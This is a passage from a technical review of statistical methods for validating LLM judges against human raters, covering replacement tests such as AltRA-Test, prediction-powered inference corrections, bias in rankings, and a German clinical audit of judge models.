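With three raters, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as a win, and so do all smaller ones. With a margin of 0.2, the judge wins against two of the three raters, A and B, and passes. With a margin of 0.1, even the smallest p-value, 0.014, is above 0.009, so the judge does not win against any rater.

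The margin matters just as much with real scores. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets. Above 0.3 nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly every model failed, so the developer has to fix the margin in advance, as in an equivalence test. The recommended margins are largest when the raters are experts, because experts cost the most. That suits a developer who mainly wants to save money, but experts often score texts in which mistakes can do serious harm, such as hospital letters, and a smaller margin may be wiser there.

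The published results for SummEval are now mostly of historical interest. At a margin of 0.2, none of the six models passed the test when the prompt had no scored examples. With four examples, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-Pro passed. In repeated samples of 100 texts, they won against an average of 77% and 59% of the raters, respectively.

These results pool all four dimensions. When each dimension was tested separately without examples, five of the six models passed on coherence, three on relevance, only Mistral on consistency, and none on fluency. A developer who looked only at the pooled result would have rejected judges that were good enough to rate coherence.

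According to Calderon and colleagues, examples helped because they moved the score distributions closer to the experts'. The alt-test compares actual scores, so a judge that ranks texts well but scores them all a point too low will probably fail. If only the ranking matters, the developer can convert each rater's scores and the judge's to ranks before running the test.

When nearly every text gets the same score, as on SummEval's consistency dimension, a judge that doesn't distinguish between texts can pass the test just by tying with the human raters. To make this less likely, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts whose majority score is rare.

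### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025) take an equivalence approach in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* Their Statistical Turing Test checks whether a group's agreement stays the same when a language model replaces one person.

The researcher calculates Krippendorff's alpha for an all-human group, then replaces each rater in turn with the model and averages the new alphas. Repeating this on many resamples of the items shows how much the results vary. The researcher then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the difference between the all-human alpha and the average alpha with the model lies within a margin. The margin is a fraction, such as 0.5, of the gap in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items.

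He and colleagues tried the test with GPT-4o mini on 100 films, which people had rated from 1 to 5, and on 100 political statements, which crowd workers had rated for truthfulness.

| | Films | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, humans only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Average alpha with GPT-4o mini in one place | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Average alpha with random ratings in one place | 0.164 | 0.090 |
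| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger of the two p-values | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Result for GPT-4o mini | Pass | Fail |

He et al. conclude that language models are better substitutes for people on matters of taste than on fact-checking. The alphas offer little support for this, since GPT-4o mini changed alpha on the political statements by only 0.002. A more likely reason for the failure is that the test was too imprecise. The margin for the statements had an SD of 0.030 between runs, so in some runs it was probably too close to zero for any model to pass. Replacing one of 43 raters also has little effect on alpha, and even random ratings lowered it by only 0.008.

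Another weakness of the p-values is that the formula treats each resample as a separate observation, so a researcher can make the test look more precise by drawing more resamples. For the films, the p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose.

### AltRA-Test

Both tests need the same raters to score many of the same texts. But crowd workers often score a few texts each, and some datasets don't record who gave which score. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues, a team that includes all three designers of the alt-test, published a replacement test without this requirement in *ALTRA-TEST*. The Alternative Annotator Test with Resampled Annotations (AltRA-Test) needs at least three human scores per text, from any raters.

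1. Take the texts that the judge and at least three people have scored. Draw from them at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. For each text, draw three of its human scores at random. These form the human panel.
3. Replace one of the three with the judge's score to form the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each panel over all the texts, and subtract the human alpha from the mixed one.
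5. Add the margin to this difference.
6. Repeat several hundred times. The judge passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = c × (3 / k) × (1 − human alpha),

where k is the number of scores in a panel and c is normally 0.1. With panels of three, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04. Larger panels dilute the effect of one replacement, so the margin shrinks as k grows.

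A panel of three contains three pairs of scores, and the judge belongs to two of them. If the judge uses each score as often as people do, the mixed alpha is one-third of the human alpha plus two-thirds of the judge's agreement with individual people. The panel's disagreement rises by 10% when the judge and a person disagree 15% more than two people do. If the human alpha is 0.60, a judge whose agreement with individual people is just over 0.54 would pass, given enough texts.

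By the same calculation, a judge that matches the human score distribution but assigns the scores at random fails by a wide margin. Its agreement with people is zero, so the mixed alpha falls from 0.60 to 0.20.

| | Alt-test | Statistical Turing Test | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Non-inferiority | Equivalence | Non-inferiority |
| Comparison | Judge against each rater in turn | Human group against groups with one replacement | Human panels against mixed panels |
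| Human scores per text | At least 3 | At least 4, in two groups | At least 3 |
| Same raters across texts | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Margin | 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the raters | Fraction of the gap between two human groups | 10% of human disagreement |
| Recommended number of texts | 50 to 100 | At least 80 | At least 100 |

### Simulations

Human ratings rarely come with a correct answer, so Omar and colleagues first tested their method on simulated texts with a known correct label. Each text had six simulated human labels, each chosen from four options. A simulated rater gave the correct label with a fixed probability and otherwise picked one at random. The researchers combined five error levels for the humans with five for the judge, so the judge was better than the humans in some cases, worse in others and equally good in the rest.

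With 200 texts, AltRA-Test passed 98% of the better judges and about 1% of the worse ones. With 100 texts, it passed 88% of the better judges and less than 5% of the worse ones. The hardest case was a judge only slightly worse than very error-prone people, which passed 8% of the time. Labels with two options, such as pass or fail, also need more texts, since even with 200 the test passed only 82% of the better judges.

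In simulations, Omar and colleagues adjusted the margins so that each test passed the same small share of worse judges. AltRA-Test then usually passed more of the better judges than the alt-test or a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test did. It also worked when each rater scored only one text. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test and used these simulations to choose c, so an independent comparison would be useful.

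The simulations also show why the test requires at least a little agreement among the human raters. A judge that guesses at random from the human score distribution removes two-thirds of a three-score panel's agreement. If the human alpha is 0.20, the loss is 0.13 and the margin is only 0.08, so the guesser fails. But if the human alpha is 0.05, the loss is 0.03 and the margin is 0.095, so the guesser passes. In the simulations, a random judge never passed when the human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but passed in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

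### Results for 18 models

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. Not every model accepts every kind of input, which left 201 pairs of judge and dataset. Judges passed in 71 pairs (35%) when prompted to reason before answering, and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompting method. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because each judge had up to five attempts on the same items.

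The results varied more between datasets than between prompts. Every judge passed the test on the star ratings implied by restaurant reviews, and none passed it on persuasiveness, hate speech, image captions or the intensity of loneliness. Using its best prompt, Gemini-3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, more than any other model. Five of those 16 had a human alpha below 0.2, where a pass means little. Without those five, it passed on 11 of 15.

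On SummEval, the human alpha was 0.60. The next table gives the results with each judge's best prompt, along with alt-test results with a margin of 0.1.

| Judge | Mixed-panel alpha | 5th percentile with margin added | AltRA-Test | Share of raters beaten in the alt-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 0.65 | +0.05 | Pass | 100% |
| Gemini-3.7 Flash | 0.61 | +0.01 | Pass | 67% |
| Gemini-3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.58 | −0.02 | Fail | 33% |
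| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.56 | −0.05 | Fail | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.56 | −0.04 | Fail | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.56 | −0.04 | Fail | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.53 | −0.07 | Fail | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | −0.09 | Fail | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | −0.10 | Fail | 67% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.42 | −0.19 | Fail | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40 | −0.21 | Fail | 0% |

Two judges passed AltRA-Test and six passed the alt-test. Qwen3-8B beat all three experts in the alt-test, even though adding it to the panel lowered alpha from 0.60 to 0.51. One possible reason is that the alt-test counts only whether the judge or the expert was closer to the other raters, so a three-point error counts no more against the judge than a one-point error, whereas alpha for ordered scores penalises large errors more heavily. The recommended expert margin of 0.2 would make the alt-test even more lenient here.

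SummEval has no correct scores, so it can't show which test is right. The two tests gave the same result for 68 of 94 judges on the nine datasets that suited both. A developer whose judge passes one test and fails the other should look at the largest errors before deciding.

AltRA-Test did well on an image dataset that does have correct labels. Omar and colleagues compared 45 combinations of model and prompt with people who labelled 94% of the images correctly. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the people passed the test, and none of the other 36 did. However, deciding whether a picture shows a cat or a truck is a much clearer task than scoring relevance.

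Judges that passed with 300 items usually needed only about 100 to pass. In the published comparison, the average minimum was between 70 and 150 items for every model except one small vision model, which needed 225. For an automated rubric, 100 texts with three human scores each would require 300 human scores per dimension.

### Judges that agree with people more than people do

Researchers disagree about how to treat a judge that raises a panel's agreement. In 49 of the 71 passes with the reasoning prompt, the mixed panel agreed more than the human one. A non-inferiority test can pass such a judge however large the increase, but an equivalence test fails it if the increase exceeds the margin. When Omar and colleagues turned AltRA-Test into an equivalence test with the same margin, the pass rate for simulated judges that were better than people fell from 98% to 3%.

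The argument for equivalence is that people can genuinely disagree. If the scores are supposed to show how readers differ, a judge that gives more uniform scores than readers do misrepresents them. The argument for non-inferiority is that a developer usually wants one good score per text, and people also disagree because they get tired or miss an error. When disagreement comes from such mistakes, an equivalence test would exclude the judges that make the fewest.

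Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, gave such judges a class of their own. Three people and 54 language models scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers first kept the 36 models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average. They then compared each model's average Cohen's kappa with the kappas between pairs of people:

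z = (model's average kappa − mean human kappa) / SD of the human kappas.

A model counted as human-like if its z was between −1 and 1, and as super-consistent if its z was above 1. Twenty-three models were human-like and four were super-consistent. "Super-consistent" means that a model agrees with people more than they agree with one another, not that it repeats its own scores from run to run.

Small changes in the cut-off change which models count as human-like and which count as super-consistent. A cut-off of 1 gives four super-consistent models, 0.5 gives six, and 1.5 gives none. The four models had kappas from 0.804 to 0.813, while people averaged 0.801. The human mean and SD in the formula also vary from one model to the next, so GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while Bagel-34B counts as super-consistent with 0.804. With only three human raters, each SD is calculated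 from three kappas.

Han and colleagues suggest that super-consistency could mean either greater reliability or oversimplified judgment. Agreement figures can't show which. Calderon and colleagues proved that the best possible judge in the alt-test returns the raters' majority label, or their mean if the scores are numerical. Such a judge would do equally well on the test whether the majority was right or wrong. A developer who wants to know why a judge agrees so well needs evidence besides the ratings, such as texts with planted errors.

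Results on DICES-350, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, give limited evidence that higher agreement does not always mean lost perspectives. Gemma-3-12B failed the Statistical Turing Test on this dataset because it raised agreement, but it passed the one-sided version. Omar and colleagues also ran AltRA-Test separately in 13 demographic groups of raters, and Gemma was the only model that passed in all of them.

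Non-inferiority is the better standard for most automated rubrics, which return one score per dimension. Equivalence suits studies of how opinions vary, but it needs more data. In simulations with a slightly wider margin, a judge exactly as error-prone as people passed the equivalence version of AltRA-Test only 36% of the time with 200 texts and 52% with 300.

### Shared errors, other texts and minority views

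Every replacement test uses human scores as its standard, so a judge can pass while making the same mistakes as the raters. If all the raters overlook the swapped digits in the swimming pool summary, a judge that also overlooks them matches the raters better than one that catches them. Omar and colleagues simulated people who tended to make one particular mistake on each text. Judges that were better than people passed 100% of the time if they shared this tendency and 91% if they didn't. Weak raters are also easy to beat, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to publish the agreement between raters alongside the result.

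A pass also applies only to texts like those in the sample. With its best prompt, Gemini-3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.72 to 0.79 for restaurant reviews but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.07 for persuasive arguments. Both tasks involve rating short English texts on an ordered scale, yet a developer could not have predicted the second result from the first.

A judge can pass by following the majority of raters. AltRA-Test draws human scores from the whole pool, so larger groups of raters count for more. In simulations with two groups that held different views, a judge that ignored the smaller group passed easily, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer errors than the human raters did.

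The safety ratings in DICES-350 may show the same effect. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all 123 raters. Three of them, Gemini-3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, failed among the 22 Latinx raters, and Luna also failed in two other groups. All the failures were narrow, and even a good judge could fail one of 13 tests by chance. The three failures among Latinx raters also aren't independent evidence, because they rest on the same human scores. A developer who needs the rubric to reflect a particular group's judgment can run the test on that group alone, which requires at least three scores per text from its members.

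## Which uses of the scores the evidence supports

Passing or failing a replacement test doesn't settle whether a judge is reliable enough for a particular use. Developers mostly use automated scores to estimate the average quality of many texts, to rank the systems that wrote them, or to accept or reject individual texts. Different errors matter for each use, so each has to be validated against different human scores.

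| Use | What the judge must get right | Human scores to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | The average over all the texts, even if single scores are wrong | A random sample of the same texts |
| Ranking systems | The differences between systems' averages | A random sample from every system |
| Single texts | Nearly every decision at the cut-off | Enough good and bad texts to count both kinds of mistake |

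### Average quality over many texts

Matching distributions are most useful when a team only wants to know what share of 10,000 replies deserves each score. If the judge's distribution on those replies matches the human one, the shares are right, regardless of which reply got which score. A high correlation with human scores would be less useful here, because a judge can rank every reply correctly and still give the wrong average score.

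The team has human scores for only some of the replies, but if it chose those replies at random, a match on the sample probably extends to the rest. The match may not hold when the team uses the same judge on next month's replies or on a new system. The team scores these to find out whether quality has changed, and a change in quality can make the judge's scores differ from human scores.

Suppose 80% of a system's texts are good, and the judge fails 10% of the good texts and passes 40% of the bad ones. The next table shows how the judge's results change if those error rates stay the same while the share of good texts changes.

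| Texts that are good | Good texts passed | Bad texts passed | Share the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5% | 2% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 72% | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 45% | 20% | 65% |

The share the judge reports is always 40% plus half the true share. It equals the true share at 80%, but every improvement or decline looks half as large as it is.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. If a judge wrongly passes a share *a* of bad texts and wrongly fails a share *b* of good ones, its pass rate is right only when the true share of good texts is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Here *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, so that share is 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. The pass rate is too high when the true share is below 80% and too low when it is above. A developer who adjusts the cut-off until the judge's pass rate matches the human one is therefore choosing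 error rates that cancel out only at the current share of good texts.

### Correcting an average with a double-scored sample

A developer can estimate the judge's average error and subtract it, rather than assume that the errors cancel. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. The judge scores all the texts, and people score a random sample of them. The developer then takes the sample's average human score minus its average judge score, and adds the difference to the judge's overall mean.

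For example, a judge's mean score on 10,000 texts is 4.1. People score 200 of them and average 0.3 points lower than the judge on the same texts, so the corrected estimate is 3.8. If the differences have an SD of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval is about

1.96 × 0.8 / √200 = 0.11

points either side. The 10,000 judge scores add almost nothing to this uncertainty. With human scores that have an SD of 1.07, as in the earlier worked example, the 200 human scores alone would give an interval of ±0.15. Getting down to ±0.11 without the judge would take about 360 human scores.

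The gain depends on correlation. If the two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation below 0.5, the differences vary more than the human scores do, and the correction is less precise than simply averaging the 200 human scores. A later version, PPI++, avoids this with a weight λ:

estimate = human mean in the sample + λ × (judge's mean on all texts − judge's mean in the sample).

A weight of 1 on the judge scores gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the human scores. With the best weight and many more judge scores than human ones, the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times what it would be with the human scores alone, where r is the correlation between judge and human scores.

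Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge this way when r² is at least 0.4 and considers it too poor to use when r² is below 0.2. By the formula above, an r² of 0.4 narrows the interval by 23%, and an r² of 0.2 narrows it by 11%. The accompanying software, evalstats, reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

PPI needs human scores from the same population whose pass rate the developer is estimating. Suppose the double-scored sample in the pass-or-fail example was collected when 80% of the texts were good. The human and judge pass rates were equal then, so the average difference is zero. When the share of good texts falls to 50%, PPI adds zero to the judge's 65% pass rate, and the estimate remains 15 percentage points too high.

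Lee and colleagues therefore prefer an older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978. It uses the judge's two error rates instead of the average difference:

corrected share = (share passed − a) / (1 − a − b) = (0.65 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 50%.

In their simulations with 200 labelled texts, the 95% intervals from this method contained the true share about 95% of the time. Intervals from the raw judge scores almost never contained it, except near the balance point.

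The correction works only if the error rates stay the same. A new system may make mistakes that are harder to spot, and an old sample can't show whether this has raised the judge's error rates. Suppose half the texts are good, and the judge now passes 60% of bad texts instead of 40%. It then passes 75% of all texts, and a correction based on the old error rates estimates that 70% are good.

Dividing by 0.5 also doubles the uncertainty in the pass rate. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge's estimate is more precise than a plain average of the same human labels. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad texts, it must be right at least 85% of the time, and about 89% when 80% of the texts are good. None of seven judges met the condition on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much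 smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

The comparison is less discouraging for PPI++, which can fall back on the human scores when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which PPI-type methods have strictly lower variance than corrections based on error rates. Using PPI++ with a fresh random sample is usually safer, because it doesn't rely on error rates from another system.

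Researchers have since extended PPI to more complicated data. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search engines, where people label single documents but quality is measured for a whole query, for example as the share of relevant results among the top ten. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers projects that use earlier votes to choose which two models to compare next, which breaks the assumption of a fixed random sample.

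### Ranking systems

If the judge's average score is off by the same amount for every system, such as half a point too low, the ranking doesn't change. Its errors on single texts also matter much less for a ranking, because many of them cancel in each system's average.

A judge that can't tell a system's good texts from its bad ones can still rank systems well if its scores are averaged over enough texts. Suppose 10% of the variance in both human and judge scores comes from which system wrote the text, and the two sets of scores agree completely on that part. The other 90% comes from differences between texts by the same system, and on that part the scores are unrelated. The correlation between single scores is then only 0.10, but the correlation between the systems' averages is 0.57 with 12 texts per system and 0.92 with 100.

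Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found the same pattern in real ratings. The 25 models gave 2,500 answers, responding to each of 20 prompts five times. Three LLM judges rated all the answers on five traits, such as how guarded or wordy an answer was, and 151 people rated 300 of them. On those 300, the correlation between the judges' and the people's ratings of individual answers ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. The correlation between their average ratings for each model ranged from 0.38 for deference to 0.78 for guardedness.

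These figures may make the judges look better than they are, because Contreras picked the 300 answers to cover low, middle and high judge scores, and a wider range of scores usually raises correlations. The traits also describe style more than quality. Even with an average correlation of 0.78, several models could still be ranked in the wrong order.

Averaging removes only errors that differ from text to text. Suppose people give system A an average of 4.0 and system B 3.8, but the judge adds 0.3 points for B's style. B then ranks first by 4.1 to 4.0, and scoring more texts makes the developer more confident in that wrong ranking.

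Adding more judges doesn't help if they share the preference. In Contreras's study, the models' average verbosity ratings from the three judges correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. No judge rated models from its own developer, so the result didn't arise because the judges recognised their own output.

*Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a shared preference changed which source was rated higher. The study compared replies by the care team and a GPT-4 bot to 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. Clinicians, who didn't know the source, rated the care team higher on completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot higher only on empathy, but the LLM judges preferred the bot.

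| Judge | Bot's average (out of 20) | Care team's average | Bot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 | 1.93 |

Three models from three companies gave the bot almost exactly the same lead, so averaging their scores would not remove it. The scores from a fourth judge, GPT-4, are hard to interpret because the study's text and its published averages conflict on which side GPT-4 scored higher. All four judges are models from 2024 or earlier.

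A judge that agrees closely with people can still produce a significant difference between two equally good systems. Arawjo ran significance tests on raw judge scores in simulations and found that, for many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that even a small bias looks significant when the judge has little random error. If the judge favours one of two equally good systems by 0.1 points and scores have an SD of 1, the expected difference is 2.2 standard errors with 1,000 texts per system and 7 with 10,000. A bias that small would hardly affect the judge's correlation with people.

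Arawjo also demonstrates the problem with a real judge that reached "substantial agreement" with human raters. The imagined researchers combined several judges, set aside texts for validation and had two people score a random subset, but they would still have published a strongly significant result that was false.

### Correcting each system separately

The developer needs a double-scored sample from each system to protect a ranking from this kind of bias. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when systems share a single sample. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points.

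| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Error rates from one shared sample | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++ with a separate sample for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Gemma was better, but the raw scores placed it well behind, and the shared correction made the error about two to three times as large. Both wrong estimates had confidence intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ correctly favored Gemma but overestimated its lead.

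The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, the share of correct answers the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A J of 1 is perfect, and a J of 0 means the judge passes correct and wrong answers equally often. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Using a sample that mixes the two models introduces an error for each of them, and the correction magnifies that error because it divides by J.

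A second subject, maths, looked safer because J was moderate and the difference in J between the models was small enough to be chance. The models were only 0.3 points apart, but raw scores put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ put it less than a point behind, with intervals that included the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J, and weakening the conclusion when J is low or the difference is large.

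Using a separate sample for each system requires many double-scored texts. With 200 per system and the earlier SD of 0.8, the corrected difference between two systems has an interval of about ±0.16 points. Narrowing it to ±0.1 takes about 490 texts per system. When the difference is smaller than the margin, the developer can report a tie.

### Accepting or rejecting single texts

Errors can't cancel out when the judge is used to decide whether to release one particular text. The developer has to know how many bad texts get through, which depends on how many there are. The pass-or-fail judge above passes 40% of bad texts and rejects 10% of good ones. When 80% of all texts are good, one in ten of the texts it passes is bad. When only half are good, nearly one in three is bad.

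Calibration can correct a constant offset in individual scores, but correcting the average cannot identify which texts were misjudged. An automated judge that is accurate enough for reporting a monthly average may therefore be unusable for filtering individual texts.

The most detailed recent evidence on this use comes from a German clinical audit by Pakull and colleagues, published in November 2026. They tested six open-weight models with 24 to 235 billion parameters on texts from one university hospital.

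| Texts | Judge's task | Human reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score seven criteria | Three or four clinicians per text | Every judge was worse than the human benchmark overall |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Score ten criteria | At least four raters per text | Most judges were close to the human benchmark |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | Pick the better one on five criteria | Four clinicians | No judge beat the human benchmark of 91% accuracy overall |
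| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Detect errors | Two oncologists | Judges found between 13% and 90% of major and critical errors |

The first two tasks used criteria adapted from the PDSQI-9. Each model was run with a basic prompt, one with detailed rules and one with scored examples. Judgments from three of the models were also combined by vote. Every judgment was run three times.

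The results depended more on the criterion than on the model. On nursing summaries, all the judges did well at scoring how comprehensible, organised and succinct a text was, with average errors of at most 0.65 points. On thoroughness, their errors ranged from 0.59 to 2.19 points. A criterion that was easy to score in one dataset could be hard in another, as succinctness was in the report summaries.

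Whether the judges did better when the experts agreed depends on the measure. On texts where all the experts agreed, the judges' score distributions differed most from the experts', but the judges' average error in points was slightly smaller than on other texts. When choosing between two summaries, the judges were much more accurate once over 60% of the experts agreed, with little further gain at full agreement.

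### What changed when a judge replaced the experts

Pakull and colleagues then picked a judge that had done well on each task and counted how many decisions would change if it replaced the experts.

The scoring model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, given scored examples. Its score differed from the expert panel's in 57.2% of cases (confidence interval 48.5% to 64.8%). Its average differences from the experts' scores show that most of its errors on any one criterion went in the same direction.

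| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Organised | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The judge also scored succinctness 1.31 points too high on the report summaries. In this case, charting the human and judge score distributions for each criterion would have revealed these shifts and given the developer enough reason to reject the judge. Calibration might remove much of the error, but the developer would need to adjust the scores separately for each dataset because the judge scored usefulness too high in one and too low in the other.

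The 57.2% includes scores that narrowly missed the panel's, and a single expert would sometimes differ from the panel too. The accuracy scores are more worrying than the total, because a hospital that trusted them would overestimate the reliability of its summaries.

For pairs of discharge summaries, the same judge changed the winner in 41.7% of cases (26.9% to 58.4%). The experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of cases and the model's in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The judge preferred the human-written summary in 66.3% of cases and the model's in 33.7%, with no ties. Those totals alone imply that at least 26% of the verdicts changed, and the other changes cancelled out in the totals.

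Some of the instability came from the order of the summaries. Swapping them reversed 17% to 34% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Every judge switched towards the model's summary more often than towards the human's. One of the judges had written the model summaries, but other judges showed a stronger preference for them, so self-recognition probably wasn't the main cause of the preference.

A large Qwen model with detailed rules missed 10.2% of the major and critical errors, with an interval from 5% to 18%. It had the best detection rate of any setup but raised so many false alarms that its overall agreement with the oncologists was the lowest. A version of the same model that reasoned before answering raised fewer false alarms but missed 38% of the errors. The choice between them depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept to avoid one missed error.

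All the texts and experts in the audit came from one hospital, and the 35 pairs of discharge summaries are a small sample. Each task used different texts, so a weak result could come from the task or from the texts. A section counted as wrong if either oncologist flagged it, so some of the misses were probably debatable. The researchers chose the judges using the same data they used to count the changed decisions, which tends to make the chosen judges look better than they are.

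The study tested no closed models, because German hospitals often can't send patient data to outside servers, and it ran the larger models in compressed form. The models date from 2025, and a current frontier model would probably do better. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how well the best current judge would perform, but the method works with any judge.

Pakull and colleagues conclude that judges like these can help compare versions of a model, provided that developers report the bias, and can flag texts for clinicians to review. They rule out unsupervised use. Comparing versions still requires repeating the check described above for each system, because the judge might overrate a new version's style. Clinicians who read only the flagged texts would not see errors in texts the judge failed to flag, so someone should also read a random sample of the rest.

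### Checking again after a change

Validation covers one combination of judge, prompt and text source. When the judge or the prompt changes, the developer can run the new version on the same texts and reuse the old human scores, which Fiedler notes requires no new labelling. When the system that writes the texts changes, the old texts no longer represent its output, and people have to score new ones.

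*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares judges of different sizes and successive releases with McNemar's test, which looks only at texts that one version got right and the other got wrong. Suppose that, of 200 double-scored texts, the old judge matched the human score on 28 that the new one missed, and the new judge matched on 12 that the old one missed. Then

(28 − 12)² / (28 + 12) = 6.4,

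which gives p = 0.01. The new judge is worse by eight percentage points, even if it's a newer and generally stronger model.

Prompt changes need the same check. In the German audit, adding the detailed rules used to train the human raters increased every model's average scoring error. Adding scored examples reduced that error for most models, but it raised one model's detection rate for clinical errors by 16.7 points and lowered another's by 14.8. No prompt improved any model's performance on all three tasks.

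In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) propose a minimum five-step protocol for checking a judge before use. They tested 21 judges on three benchmarks in which the judge picks the better of two answers, and collected about 541,000 judgments.

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to exact agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders, and measure how far the judge's choice of one position departs from 50%.
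3. Run the judge at least three times with the randomness setting at zero and without stored responses.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one about people's preferences and one about correct answers.
5. If the judge repeats its verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The last step is needed because a judge can be consistently wrong. The small model Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, but it chose one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, its kappa was only 0.289.

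The evidence for step 4 is also strong. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks.

The evidence for step 1 is less clear than it looks. On MT-Bench, exact agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Much of this gap probably arose because exact agreement left out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to have included them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to agreement by chance, but with three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one in three, exact agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.77, and the best judge's kappa was 0.51.

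A developer has to adapt this protocol for a rubric that scores one text at a time. There are no positions to swap, so the developer can better test for bias by making edits that shouldn't affect the score. Public benchmarks can't replace the developer's own double-scored sample. The protocol also doesn't check whether the judge is too harsh or too generous.

Finally, a judge can change without the developer doing anything. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without notice, and their results cover only five weeks in March and April 2026. Rerunning the judge every month on a fixed set of human-scored texts would take little effort and would catch such a change.
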